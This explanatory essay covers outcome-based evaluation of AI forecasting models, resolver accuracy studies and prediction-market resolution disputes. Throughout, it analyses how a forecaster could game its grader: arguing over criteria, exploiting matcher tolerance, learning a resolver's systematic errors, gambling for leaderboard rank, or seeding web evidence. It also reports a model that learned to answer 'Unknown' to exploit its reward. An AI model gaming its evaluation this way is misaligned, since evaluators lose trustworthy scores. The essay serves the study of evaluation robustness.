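# Persuading the Grader in Outcome-Based AI Evaluation

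## How a prediction gets its score, and where argument can enter

Outcome-based evaluation scores an AI system by what later happens rather than by how good its answer looks at the time. For example, a system forecasts an election or draws up a plan, and someone later compares the answer with the result and enters a score. Researchers use the method to test and train forecasting models. The comparison needs a grader, meaning any person, group or model whose verdict becomes the score. Arguments can sway a grader, so a capable system might gain more by disputing what the result counts as than by predicting it correctly. Two proposed safeguards are to fix the criteria for success in advance and to have a second system argue the other side before a judge.

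### From question to number

On 24 February 2025, President Trump held a press conference with President Macron of France. One of that day's questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, was "Will Trump say 'Ukraine' 20+ times during Macron presser today?" In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave the question to a language model they were training to forecast. The model wrote that the subject would certainly come up but that twenty mentions was improbable, and it gave a probability of 0.000.

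Scoring a prediction starts with resolution criteria, the written rules for which events make it count as true or false. For this press conference, Struct's *will trump say nato during macron presser today* preserves a third-party copy of the rules for a sister market on whether Trump would say "NATO". The "Ukraine" market very probably used the same wording. Under these rules, any use of the word by Trump counts, whatever the context, including in answers to reporters. Plurals, possessives and compound words count, but other forms do not. Video of the event is the source used to resolve the market.

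The evidence becomes available after the event. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Emmanuel Macron of France* (2025) reproduces the official transcript, in which Trump says "Ukraine" eight times and "Ukrainians" twice. Macron says "Ukraine" more often, but the question is only about Trump. Under the rules, the video is the final authority, though it would have to differ greatly from the transcript to change the answer.

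A resolver, the grader that settles a forecasting question once the outcome is in, must now turn the evidence into a verdict. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes resolution as closer to fact-checking than to forecasting, because the resolver has to establish whether a past event occurred, given the evidence and the criteria, while the forecaster needs well-judged probabilities about future events. Here, both eight and ten mentions are well short of twenty, so the criteria require a verdict of No.

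The last step is arithmetic. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the recorded outcome *y*, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the verdict is Yes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is No. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A bad forecasting habit can still score well on a single question. With a verdict of No, the model's forecast of 0.000 on the "Ukraine" question scores a perfect 0, but Turtel and colleagues present it as a failure because a good forecaster does not give zero probability to something that is merely unlikely. Over the 1,265 questions in their test set, the average score was 0.190 for their most accurate system and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

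The formula also rewards honest forecasts. Suppose the chance of a Yes verdict is *q*. The expected score of a forecast *p* is then *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). If the forecaster can't influence *q*, they can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state the true chance. But *q* is the chance that the resolver will record Yes, and the formula has no term for what actually happened.

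Outcome scoring appeals most where people cannot tell good reasoning from bad. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason for training on results that detailed, correct examples of forecasting reasoning are hard to obtain, while a trainer can look up the eventual answer. The trainer doesn't have to wait for that answer, because a model's training data stops at some date and the trainer can ask about later events whose outcomes are already known. The signal is noisy, however, because a model that reasons badly still has about an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and when it is right, training reinforces the bad reasoning.

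### The event, the required outcome and the recorded outcome

In the press-conference example, the event, the outcome that the criteria require and the verdict all agree. They can differ, and then the reward depends only on the recorded outcome, which is the verdict that enters the score.

A forecasting question can resolve No even when the event it asks about happened. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on the online exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had been launched and had left North Korean airspace, and the department declined to do so, citing national security. The contract resolved No. A forecaster who had put the chance at 0.9, on good evidence that a launch was coming, would have received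 a Brier score of 0.81, the same as if there had been no launch. The exchange applied its rules correctly. If there was a fault, it was in the choice of source, and Gil does not think that choice was obviously wrong, since the department's reports usually track launches.

Resolvers also misapply sound criteria. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an automated resolver that settled 1,499 questions, and a hand check of 100 of its verdicts. The check found one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and two questions that should have been annulled, meaning removed from the score because they cannot be settled. The resolver, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tended to take search snippets at face value without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. These look like ordinary mistakes by a resolver working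 alone, with no forecaster pressing for either answer. Careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes a question, even with AI assistance. At that pace, checking the whole set would take about 325 hours, so most recorded outcomes will go into the score unchecked.

### How far the system's own words reach

A system's chance of influencing the recorded outcome depends on what the grader gets to read.

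Turtel and colleagues trained a model that reads a question and some news headlines, reasons in writing, and submits one probability. Its reward is the negative Brier score, calculated from an outcome that comes from Polymarket and does not depend on the model's reasoning. In some runs, a separate scorer also deducts reward for gibberish, stray foreign-language passages or a missing explanation, and can add a bonus for the quality of the explanation, so fluent writing might earn a little extra reward.

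*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, shows the same separation in the opening prompt for its resolver model. The prompt has slots for the question, the criteria and the start and end dates, but none for a forecaster's reasoning. The model can also search the news. It is instructed to declare a question unresolvable if the criteria are ambiguous, the evidence is indirect or conflicting reports cannot be reconciled, so doubtful cases are left out of the score.

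Chandak and colleagues wanted forecasts that go beyond yes or no. One of their sample questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Under the question's criteria, the source of truth is an official announcement by the Ukrainian parliament, but the reference answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, came from a live blog in *The Guardian*. The forecasting model submits a name and a probability *q*, and a second model decides whether the name matches the reference. A match scores 1 − (*q* − 1)² and a miss scores −*q*². Higher scores are better here. At a confidence of 0.9, a match scores 0.99 and a miss scores −0.81. Their preferred training reward adds another point for a match.

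Here a few of the system's own words reach a grader, since the reference answers usually run to one to three words. The matcher has to accept variations such as "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" for "Geoffrey Hinton", and a model under training could in principle learn which phrasings slip through. Chandak and colleagues guarded against this by using one matcher in training and a different one in testing. The two agreed on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found them accurate in at least 95% of cases. Changing matchers would expose a trick that works on only one of them, but not a weakness they share. The question set was also unusually clean, because an automated filter had removed 60% of the candidate questions, most often because the source article did not settle them unambiguously.

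**A right to contest the verdict.** If evaluators let an AI system appeal its score, it would be in the same position as people who dispute the outcome of a bet. Human bets provide the clearest examples. Gil describes one that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016, on whether by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away free. An arbiter settled the bet but was not certain of the ruling even afterwards. Disputes on prediction markets can be less good-natured. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* uses "dispute hunting" to mean challenges that rest on a technicality, such as a source that has not yet published its update, when nobody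 seriously doubts the result.

A system's words have the most influence on its grade when it gives an account of its own results. Suppose a hospital asks a system for a plan to shorten waiting times, and a year later asks whether the plan worked. Waits have fallen by a tenth, but the hospital has also hired nurses and changed the point at which it starts counting. The system writes a report on what happened and how much of it the plan explains, and the grader decides after reading that report. The grader is then judging an argument, and much of what it knows about the outcome may come from the party it is grading. A debate, in which a second system argues against the first, would at least give the grader a rival account. Chandak and colleagues left long-form forecasts out of their work because "it is unclear how to grade these", so their results do not cover the setting with the most room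 for argument.

### Persuasion, tampering and causing the event

A forecaster can obtain a favourable verdict by interfering with the evidence as well as by argument. In April 2026 a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris twice jumped to about 22°C in the evening, and each time a Polymarket user won a bet on the unexpected reading, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. The winnings were $14,000 and then $20,000. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the second jump was from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, with a sudden drop in humidity. France's weather service filed a complaint of tampering, but nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports were published.

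If someone did heat the sensor, they didn't need to persuade anybody. Polymarket settled its Paris temperature contracts on that station's readings, so a resolver who read the figure correctly and followed the rules would still have recorded a false temperature. A second thermometer might have helped, but clearer criteria or a better judge would have made little difference. From 19 April, Polymarket used readings from Le Bourget airport instead.

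A forecaster can also cause the predicted event. Gil repeats a story about a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. Someone went on his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and suggested there could be more. If a payment changes what a person does, the count and the verdict are still correct, but the question no longer measures what it was meant to.

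Persuasion tries to change how the grader interprets the event and the evidence, without altering either. Its most relevant form is resolution lawyering, which means trying to win a favourable verdict by arguing over what the criteria mean or which evidence counts. At a threshold of twenty, the "Ukraine" question left nothing to argue over. If the threshold were ten and the question used the wording of the "NATO" rules, the answer would depend on whether the two uses of "Ukrainians" counted. The rules count plurals but no other forms. On a plain reading, "Ukrainians" is the plural of a different word, so the verdict is No. A trader holding Yes would reply that the word names Ukraine's people in the plural, and that the rules count any usage regardless of context. This argument is weak, but both sides would be watching the same video, and a forecast of 0.9 would score 0.01 if the resolver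 accepted the trader's argument and 0.81 if not.

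## The view that later outcomes put the score beyond argument

The trader who wants "Ukrainians" to count needs somebody to listen, but an AI forecaster in training usually has no audience for its arguments. It states a probability, and a resolver looks up what happened without seeing anything else the forecaster wrote. Supporters of outcome-based evaluation favor it in large part because a system can't argue its way to a better score if nobody reads its arguments.

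Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) make the case most clearly in *Future-as-Label*. They contrast their method with having one language model grade another's answers. Such a judge works from the same information as the model it grades, so the reward can carry the judge's biases. Their resolver instead works from news published after the forecast date, which the forecaster has not seen. The resolver is also a model that stays fixed during training. It can still get an answer wrong, but they argue that its errors only add noise because the forecaster cannot cause them.

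### What isolation prevents

Some arithmetic shows how far this is right. Suppose the criteria will require a Yes with probability *q*, and the resolver records the wrong verdict at random in a share *e* of cases. The chance of a recorded Yes is then

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *q* + *e*(1 − 2*q*)

With *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, this comes to 0.86, so the forecaster's best answer is 0.86 instead of 0.9. Random errors pull forecasts a little towards one half. Because the forecaster's wording doesn't affect how often these errors occur, training cannot reward one wording over another.

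Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. Suppose a resolver records No whenever a quick search turns up nothing. It will repeatedly be wrong about obscure events, and a forecaster trained on its verdicts will score best by predicting No for those events too. The forecaster can learn the resolver's habits without ever communicating with it. Its score still doesn't depend on how persuasively it writes, but it does better by predicting what the resolver will record than by predicting what will happen.

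*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a study from the forecasting company FutureSearch, goes further and describes forecasting in its introduction as a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". This claim is too strong even where nobody can argue with the resolver. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a way to game a forecasting benchmark by submitting only numbers. They imagine a forecaster in 2023 who is asked about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won.

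In the simplest case, the election alone decides every question. A careful forecaster answers 0.5 throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The gambler gets a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score, 1, the other half. Its average of 0.5 is much worse, but it has an even chance of topping the leaderboard, while the careful forecaster has almost none. Ranking forecasters by Brier score can therefore reward gambling, even though honest forecasts get the best score on average. Isolating the resolver doesn't fix this, but asking a wide range of unrelated questions helps. FutureSearch aimed for such a range. In a sample of question pairs from within each topic, a language model rated 70% as completely different from each other and only 2% as quite similar.

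### How often an isolated resolver is right

An isolated resolver is only useful if its verdicts are mostly correct, and the FutureSearch team measured this. In the autumn of 2025, the team had AI agents with web access turn 2,500 pieces of text, four-fifths of them news articles, into 14,073 questions. Other agents then graded the questions, and the team kept only those with top marks for quality, lack of ambiguity, and whether an automated agent could settle them. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. One question was whether Bulgaria would have at least eight F-16 Block 70 aircraft in the country by the end of the year. Expert forecasters hired by the team rated 149 of the generated questions and rejected 12, about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

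In January 2026 three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. Two shared a prompt and the third had a different one. Where the three did not all agree, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. The prompt contains the question, its background and its criteria, but no forecast. Its instructions are to read the criteria very literally and to write a justification that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question and was looking for loopholes. The team evidently had resolution lawyering in mind, but the loser is imaginary and never replies to the agent's justification.

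The process recorded 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled 5. The three Gemini agents did not all agree on 131 questions, or 8.7%. The two with identical prompts disagreed 70 times, and each disagreed with the third 100 to 102 times. Some variation comes from running the same agent twice, but rewording the instructions seems to have changed some verdicts too. This is slight evidence that the wording of what these resolvers read affects their verdicts, even when nobody has written it to favour an answer. When only two of the Gemini agents agreed, the tiebreaker sided with them 74% of the time.

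The hand check of 100 questions found the four errors described earlier, two wrong verdicts and two missed annulments. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, and the team gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. A 4.9% rate would mean about 73 wrong entries among all 1,499 questions, and the interval corresponds to between 24 and 147. That accuracy is good enough for many purposes. The team also estimates that 3.9% of its questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

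The resolvers were weakest at recognising that a question had no answer. The human checker would have annulled three of the 100 questions because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named source did not publish the figure for the other two. The automated process caught one of the three. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and all five annulments came from the tiebreaker. At the human checker's rate, about 45 questions should have been dropped from the score. A forecaster with a right to be heard would have the most to say about questions like these, because the criteria don't support either answer.

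Some of the mistakes also followed a pattern. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular executive orders. Searches turned up no report of it, and the Gemini agents took that as evidence that it had not happened, but they were wrong. Answering the question properly required working through a database. Another question concerned grant awards on a government web page. Gemini saw a "last updated" date in the right period and stopped there. Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page. A vote among several copies of one model does little to prevent such mistakes, because the copies tend to take the same shortcut.

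The team then used the verdicts to score five forecasting models on the full set.

| Forecasting model | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |

Within each family, the larger model did better, as expected if the questions measure skill. Extra effort also appeared to help. On a sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also had research and forecasts on related smaller questions, although the intervals overlap.

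Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver, so if it misreads certain questions in the same way in both roles, its score will look better than it should. Each wrong verdict changes the comparison with GPT-5 by twice the gap between their two forecasts. If two verdicts per hundred were wrong, they could account for the whole lead of 0.015 only if Gemini's forecasts on those questions were, on average, about 0.375 closer to the mistaken answer than GPT-5's, which seems unlikely. If one verdict in ten were wrong, an average gap of 0.075 would be enough, which is more plausible. A simple bias towards the Gemini family can't explain the table, because GPT-5 finished ahead of both Gemini 2.5 models.

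### Training on what happened

Outcome-based training uses the same arrangement to improve a model. *Future-as-Label* belongs to the first of the four arrangements described in the previous section, in which the grader receives a bare number. An automated process takes news up to a certain date and writes a yes-or-no question about what might follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads later news and archives and decides whether the event occurred, and the process discards any question it can't settle with high confidence. All of this happens before training starts, so the verdict is recorded before the forecaster begins to reason.

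The forecaster, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B, reads only material from before the cut-off date, reasons in writing and ends with a probability *p*. Its reward is the log score:

Reward = *y* log(*p*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *y* is again the recorded outcome. A forecast of 0.9 scores −0.11 if that outcome is Yes and −2.30 if it is No, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The model answers each question four times, all four attempts are scored against the same outcome, and training strengthens those that beat their average. After a recorded Yes, the attempt that gave the highest probability always scores best, whether or not the resolver was right and however good the reasoning was.

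Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 0.5, to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 automatically generated questions. Calibration error, which measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, fell from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus questions and from 0.173 to 0.060 on the generated ones. The trained model also beat a related model with seven times as many parameters on both sets. The gain on human-written questions suggests that it learned more than the quirks of the question generator. But Turtel and colleagues give no error rate for their resolver, so it is hard to say how many of the training verdicts were wrong.

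These events were already over when the further training took place, so the results depend on the answers not being in the model's original training data. The forecasts in both test sets date from February 2025 onwards. Chandak and colleagues, who trained models from the same family, note that its developers released the models in April 2025 and published no cutoff date for the training data. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's release date is the only strict limit on what its training data could include. The original data may therefore have contained some of the early test answers. The version without further training learned from the same data, which makes the comparison fairer, though further training might teach a model to make better use of information it already has.

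*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by asking about the next day. Each evening at eight, the system collects questions from a pool of 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given date. An AI agent must search the web at least once and then give a probability. At half past eight the following evening, a routine written for that source tries to retrieve the result, using details stored with the question, such as the web address and the expected date. The reward is the negative Brier score, and an agent that fails to give a valid probability receives −1, the lowest possible reward.

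This is also a purer form of the bare-number arrangement, because a routine that matches a published figure to a question leaves hardly any grader to persuade. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated on a fixed set of 500 questions. They also improved on a separate daily benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. But a routine like this copies false readings as well as true ones, so it would not have protected against a heated thermometer in Paris.

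Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues dropped them from training. Some sources were late, and some events may have been postponed or cancelled. Dropping these questions keeps guesswork out of the reward, but it also means that the agents train on events whose outcomes appear promptly and in a standard form, which are the events people are least likely to argue about.

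A forecaster may write out a case for its answer without being rewarded for it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 2,113 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. The agent submits a probability and a written rationale, but its reward, 1 − (*p* − *y*)², depends only on the probability *p* and the outcome *y*. Training cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Its final Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5. The agent was much better calibrated after training, but it was still not a skilful forecaster on these questions, which were hard by design. The labels do depend on people, since traders can contest a Polymarket verdict, but they rarely do, and the agent takes no part in those disputes.

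### What a short answer lets through

In the free-form forecasts of Chandak and colleagues, the grader receives a short answer. A forecaster could exploit the matching model's tolerance for variations in wording. It might learn, for instance, that a vague answer or one with two names sometimes passes.

A false match would greatly increase a model's reward. Under the reward that Chandak and colleagues prefer, a match at confidence *q* earns 1 + 2*q* more than a miss, which is 2.8 points at a confidence of 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 2. Training also gives a model many chances to stumble on a trick. The model answered each of about 52,000 free-form training questions eight times, producing roughly 417,000 answers to grade in every pass. If the training and test matchers disagreed as often on these answers as on the responses used to compare them, they would have disagreed on about 12,500 per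 pass, and one of them would have been wrong each time.

Two details of the evaluation offer some reassurance that the model did not mainly learn to fool its matcher. The reported gains come from the separate test matcher, and the manual checks of the grading covered answers to 207 questions from both the original and the trained model. The model did learn to exploit a weakness elsewhere in the scoring. When the reward was the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, which guarantees a score close to zero. Adding the extra point for a match reduced that to about 4%. This behavior required no grading errors, but it shows how readily a model can learn whatever the scoring allows.

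The same work contains an example of what a forecaster loses when it can't contest its score. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff in a trade announcement by 30 July 2025, and the reference answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a confidence of 0.85 and lost 0.72 points. Late in training, it answered China with a confidence of 0.3, which was also wrong but lost only 0.09 points. It had learned to hedge, as the designers intended. Yet nothing in the question's criteria limits such tariffs to one country. A forecaster who named a different country, and could point to an official announcement of a 25% tariff on it by the deadline, would have a fair complaint but no way to raise it. Preventing forecasters from arguing with the grader blocks good objections as well as bad ones, so the designers have to find faulty questions themselves.

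### Resolvers under pressure, and plans

The evidence for this view comes from resolvers that nobody was trying to persuade. FutureSearch's estimate of 4.9% is for agents that read a question and searched the web. It can't be applied to a resolver that also reads a capable system's argument for one verdict. The true rate in that setting might be similar or much higher, and the hand check doesn't show which.

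Keeping the forecaster's reasoning out of the prompt may not be enough either, because the resolver also searches the web. A system that could publish articles or brief journalists could influence the resolver that way, and Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to rely on search snippets would make that easier. The forecasters in these experiments could at most search, not publish, and the training in *Future-as-Label* used only events that were already over. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists feedback between deployed forecasts and the outcomes they concern as a topic for future work.

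The case also weakens as the task moves from yes-or-no events to plans. Xu and colleagues limit their survey to predictions that an explicit rule can score. They exclude both commentary that contains no scorable forecast and retrospective causal inference, which estimates the effect something had in the past. Judging the hospital plan from the previous section requires such an estimate, because somebody has to separate the plan's effect on waiting times from the effects of the new nurses and the new way of counting.

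The system could turn part of the plan into a forecast by stating the probability that the average wait, under today's counting rule, will be below a certain number of days by a certain date. An isolated resolver could then read the figure from the hospital's records. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* suggests a related extension to conditional questions, which ask whether an outcome will follow if someone enacts a policy. Such a question can be scored only if the hospital adopts the plan, and a Yes still doesn't separate the plan's effect from that of the new nurses. A comparison with similar hospitals that did not adopt the plan would help, but someone would have to choose the hospitals and defend the choice. If the system that wrote the plan supplies that analysis, a grader will again have to judge its arguments.

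## The view that the contest moves to what the outcome counts as

The hospital plan is hard to grade because someone has to decide what shortened the waits. On the opposing view, ordinary yes-or-no questions have a milder form of the same problem. People write resolution criteria in everyday language before they know what will happen, and a resolver must later apply them to events the writers may not have imagined. If someone with a stake in the score can speak to the resolver at that point, they can still try to influence the grade by arguing about how the criteria apply to the outcome.

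Take the question of whether Bulgaria would have at least eight F-16s in the country by the end of the year. Suppose six had joined its air force and two more had landed on 30 December but still belonged to the manufacturer. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about the answer, unless the criteria covered the case. The introduction to FutureSearch's *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* calls forecasting ungameable, but also notes that even professionally curated questions frequently "face disputes over resolution".

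Keeping the forecaster away from the resolver keeps one interested party out of such disagreements but doesn't settle them. Prediction markets show what happens when interested parties can take part, because traders who lose money on a verdict can say publicly why they think it is wrong.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

After Russia's full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine began wearing military-style clothes in public. On 28 February 2025, a reporter in the Oval Office asked him why he wasn't wearing a suit, and he replied that he would wear one after the war. He used the word *kostyum*, which, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*, can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. In April, Polymarket opened a market on whether he would wear a suit before June, and on 22 May it opened a second on whether he would do so before July.

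Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the second contract. The contract would resolve to Yes if authentic photographs or video, both taken and released between 22 May and 30 June 2025, showed Zelenskyy "wearing a suit", and to No otherwise. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting". The contract excluded doctored images, which never became an issue, but did not define "suit" or specify which outlets were credible.

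On 28 May Zelenskyy visited Berlin in a black jacket and dark trousers, without a tie. The next day a trader proposed that the first market should resolve Yes, and someone disputed it. A Yes share pays a dollar if the verdict is Yes, so its price in cents is roughly the market's estimate of the probability. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* describes the price jumping from under 1 cent to over 80, then collapsing. Polymarket refers disputed verdicts to holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA, whose votes count in proportion to their holdings. They decided he had not worn a suit yet.

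On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in The Hague in what Polymarket Guide describes as the same outfit. This time several headlines called it a suit. A trader proposed Yes in the second market on 25 June, someone disputed it, and 92.74% of the voting power went to "no suit yet". Someone proposed Yes again on 30 June, eight minutes before the deadline. On 1 July Polymarket clarified that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed a suit, and 93.76% then voted for "no suit yet".

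According to Polymarket Guide's *The Final Vote*, voters could not return a final No on a proposal made before the deadline, so a third vote followed on 6 and 7 July. On the first day UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of many token holders, announced that it would support a 50-50 verdict. It switched to No the next day, citing the risk of the financial penalty that UMA imposes on voters in the minority. No won with 93.25%, and the market resolved No on 8 July.

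Accounts of the reversals differ. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* describes a market that resolved Yes on 1 July and then flipped to No. Peaster (2025), in *Polymarket's Suit Saga*, also wrote that it first resolved Yes. Polymarket Guide, whose account leans towards the No side, records only proposals to resolve Yes, all of which voters rejected. The first two reports most likely treated a proposed Yes as a final resolution.

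By the end, traders had bought and sold $242 million of shares. This figure counts a share each time it changes hands, so it overstates how much money depended on the final verdict. In late June, DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* had put the total at just over $14 million. The Defiant calculated that more than 57% of the final volume, about $138 million, came in the last six days, after the market should have closed. Nothing Zelenskyy wore during those days could change the answer, so traders were forecasting the verdict.

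Individuals could also have a lot at stake. Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "No" Side* follows the largest holder of Yes shares, who traded as Insect-Killer and spent over $330,000 on a position that would have paid $13.4 million. He sold everything on 5 July at a loss of $262,654.

### Four things to argue about

Much of the argument was about what "suit" means. People who wanted a Yes pointed out that dictionaries define a suit as a jacket and trousers made of the same cloth. People who wanted a No replied that the jacket was more stylised than a normal suit jacket and that he wore no tie. Experts could not settle the question. According to Peaster, the menswear writer Derek Guy thought the outfit met the technical definition but fell short of what most people expect of a suit. The fashion historian Zoya Zvynyatskivska similarly told the Kyiv Independent that he was wearing a suit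 if the word means a matching jacket and trousers, but not if it requires a white shirt and tie.

Viktor Anisimov, who designed the jacket and presumably knew more about it than anybody else, recalled in The Star's *Volodymyr Zelenskyy does wear suits* (2025) that he got calls asking whether it was a suit. More facts about the jacket would not have helped, because the two sides disagreed about what the word "suit" meant.

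Some traders tried to avoid defining a suit by arguing about which sources counted. DL News quotes a Discord post by Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's online community, who wrote of the criteria that "they ask if the media believes it is a suit", not what the reader believes. This is a good reading of the contract, but it led to a dispute about which media were credible and what they had written. The BBC used "black suit" in its headline but described a black jacket, trousers and shirt in the article. Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute* counts only two credible outlets that called the outfit a suit outright, Politico and PBS, and PBS did so only in a photo caption. The *New York Times* wrote of a "suit jacket" and Reuters of "suit-style jackets", while the Associated Press did not mention Zelensky's clothes. DL News, however, reported that most outlets covering the event had said he wore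 a suit.

Hamilton compiled more than 14 pages of screenshots and commentary. An unsigned brief, *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket "Zelenskyy Suit" Market*, shows how far such advocacy can go. It lists about fifty sources as having explicitly called the outfit a suit, but they include Reuters, which wrote "suit-style jackets", and another outlet that said the outfit looked "almost like" a classic suit. One entry closely matches a sentence from coverage of the May visit, before the summit, that Polymarket Guide's *The Berlin Proposal* quotes. A resolver who only counted the entries would see overwhelming agreement, and checking them all would take far longer than reading the conclusion. The brief also accuses voters of collusion, but The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied it.

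One person added a photograph of Zelenskyy to Wikipedia's page on suits. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Narrative Escalates*, the change lasted only minutes. This was closer to tampering with the evidence than to interpreting it, although Wikipedia was not one of the contract's named sources.

The No side's most useful argument was precedent. In Struct's copy of *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before June?*, which had nearly identical rules, voters had already ruled that the Berlin outfit was not a suit, and Zelenskyy was now wearing the same clothes. Supporters of Yes answered that the contract depended on the reporting, which had changed even if the jacket had not. The coverage only partly supported this reply. The *New York Times* had called the outfit a "black suit" in Berlin but a "suit jacket" in The Hague, a change that favored No. One trader thought this suggested the two terms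 were interchangeable, and critics replied that different reporters had written the articles.

An earlier verdict can also supply a fact for a later question. Polymarket Guide gives the example of a market on whether Elon Musk would leave DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting initiative. Someone could object that he had never formally joined, but an earlier market had resolved that he had, which shaped the reading of the later one. A forecaster in such a market needs to know what past resolvers decided, whether or not they were right.

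The last kind of argument sets the text of the criteria against their intent. Polymarket Guide describes the original suit market as "essentially a leveraged bet on peace", because Zelenskyy had linked wearing a suit to the end of the war. On that view, the market was hardly meant to cover an outfit worn in wartime. Yet neither contract mentioned the war, and some traders had bought Yes shares hoping that his clothes would qualify on a technicality. According to the guide, the criteria generally come first, and resolvers also consider how a reasonable participant would have understood the market when it opened. For instance, most people who bet on whether someone ate a sandwich would not expect a hot dog to count, even if some definitions include it.

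Intent can widen criteria as well as narrow them. The guide suggests that a market on whether Donald Trump gives someone a nickname should count anything that clearly works as one, even if it doesn't resemble the listed examples. An advocate can therefore appeal to either the text or the intent, whichever helps their case. In the suit dispute, the final No is defensible because the criteria required a consensus and major outlets had chosen different words. A Yes would also have been defensible, based on the dictionary meaning of "suit" and the number of headlines.

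### A ceasefire with whom?

Disputes of this kind also arise over more serious events. In April 2026 Polymarket had a market on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Garrick Wilhelm, a new trader from British Columbia, bet $567 that they would not, because he thought Hezbollah would never agree. Israel then announced a truce with the Lebanese government. Some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah, but Wilhelm read the rules carefully and disagreed. The Wall Street Journal reported that 87% of the voting tokens went against him. He complained to token holders but could not change the result.

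Accrue's *Israel x Hezbollah Ceasefire extended by...?* reproduces a later contract that refers to "the 10-day ceasefire agreement between Israel and Hezbollah" as an established fact. Wilhelm's forecast about Hezbollah may have been right in the sense he had in mind, but he needed to predict whether voters would treat an agreement with one party as an agreement with another.

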